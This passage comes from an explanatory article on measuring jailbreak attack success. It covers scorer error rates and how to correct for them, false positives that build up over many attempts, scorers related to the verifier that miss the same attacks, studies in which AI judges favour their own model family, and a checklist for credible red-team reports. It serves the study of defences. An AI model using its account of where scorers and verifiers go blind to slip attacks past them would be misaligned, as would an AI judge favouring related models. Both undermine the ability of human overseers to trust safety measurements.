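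With those error rates, a true ASR of 22% becomes a reported 23%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. A true ASR of 1% becomes 4.8%, and a true ASR of 90% becomes 83%. The scorer therefore makes strong defences look weaker and weak ones look stronger. A reader who knows its error rates can reverse the calculation:

t = (reported ASR − f) / (r − f)

The correction works only if the scorer makes mistakes at the same rate on the new responses. Mu's second set left out plain refusals, which are presumably easy to score, so the true figure for a system that mostly refuses could be closer to the reported one.

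Another scorer in Mu's comparison, from the JailbreakBench benchmark, agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set. But only 73 of the 330 responses were real successes, so labeling every response a failure would have agreed with people 78% of the time. The scorer's precision was 64.7%, which means more than a third of the responses it counted as successes were failures.

Some scorers overcount successful attacks, and others undercount them by much more. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested scorers on 596 responses that people had labelled. A classifier trained for the job had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835. Recall divided by precision gives the ratio of counted to real successes, so the classifier counted about 17% too many. Three general language models recognised between 6% and 65% of the real successes. The worst of them counted only about 7% of the true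 number, which would make a defence look much stronger than it is.

The chance of a scoring error grows with the number of attempts, as does an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a scorer wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, and a test counts a task as broken if the scorer flags any of 1,000 responses. Even if the system never gives a harmful answer, the test will count about 63% of tasks as broken (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

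*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect in practice. People labelled 6,642 responses that a scorer had marked as harmful and judged only 1,437 (22%) harmful. One attack, which makes up to 10,000 tries per request, had the highest reported success rate on one model and the lowest after correction for false positives. The paper also found that four other scorers did little better than chance. That test used only responses that the first scorer had flagged, which excludes most of the easy cases, so the four scorers would do better on ordinary output. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each task instead of stopping at the first.

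### Scorers related to the verifier

A scorer closely related to the verifier is particularly unreliable because it tends to miss the same attacks. Suppose a verifier lets through 100 of 1,000 harmful answers, a true attack success rate (ASR) of 10%. An unrelated scorer that misses 10% of harmful answers at random would recognise 90 of those 100, giving an ASR of 9%. A related scorer might have the same overall error rate, missing 100 of the 1,000 answers, but if 60 of those misses were among the answers the verifier let through, the measured ASR would be only 4%.

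Research on how models grade each other supports this concern, though it covers answer quality rather than safety. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates weaker models most when they come from its own developer or family, and they recommend checking every pairing of judge and model against known answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and found that Claude and GPT judges still gave higher scores to their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In a test on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

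The same concern applies to Zeng and colleagues' results, because GPT-5.6-Sol scored attacks, including its own, on graders that related models had repaired. On the repaired Terminal-Bench graders, with access to the code, Sol's recorded success rate was 49.3%, well below Claude Opus 5's. The difference may be real, but a scorer from another developer should confirm it before anyone ranks the two attackers.

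### What a credible report states

Readers also need to know how much of a defence's effect comes from separation. When a developer adds a verifier and attacks fail more often, the cause may be the extra check, a better model or the separation itself. Zeng and colleagues could distinguish these causes because they also ran their repairs without isolating the graders. Anthropic's figures with and without probes show what the probes add, but not the effect of separating them further from the model.

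A credible report states:

- what the attacker could see, from the defence's weights to only the final answer
- the budget in attempts, hours or money, with success rates both per attempt and per task
- what feedback the attacker got after each attempt, and whether the attacker could use it
- who attacked and who scored the results, with the scorer's error rate against human labels
- how much harmless work the defence blocked or spoiled, at the same thresholds
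- how the same defence performed against the same attacker with its separation removed
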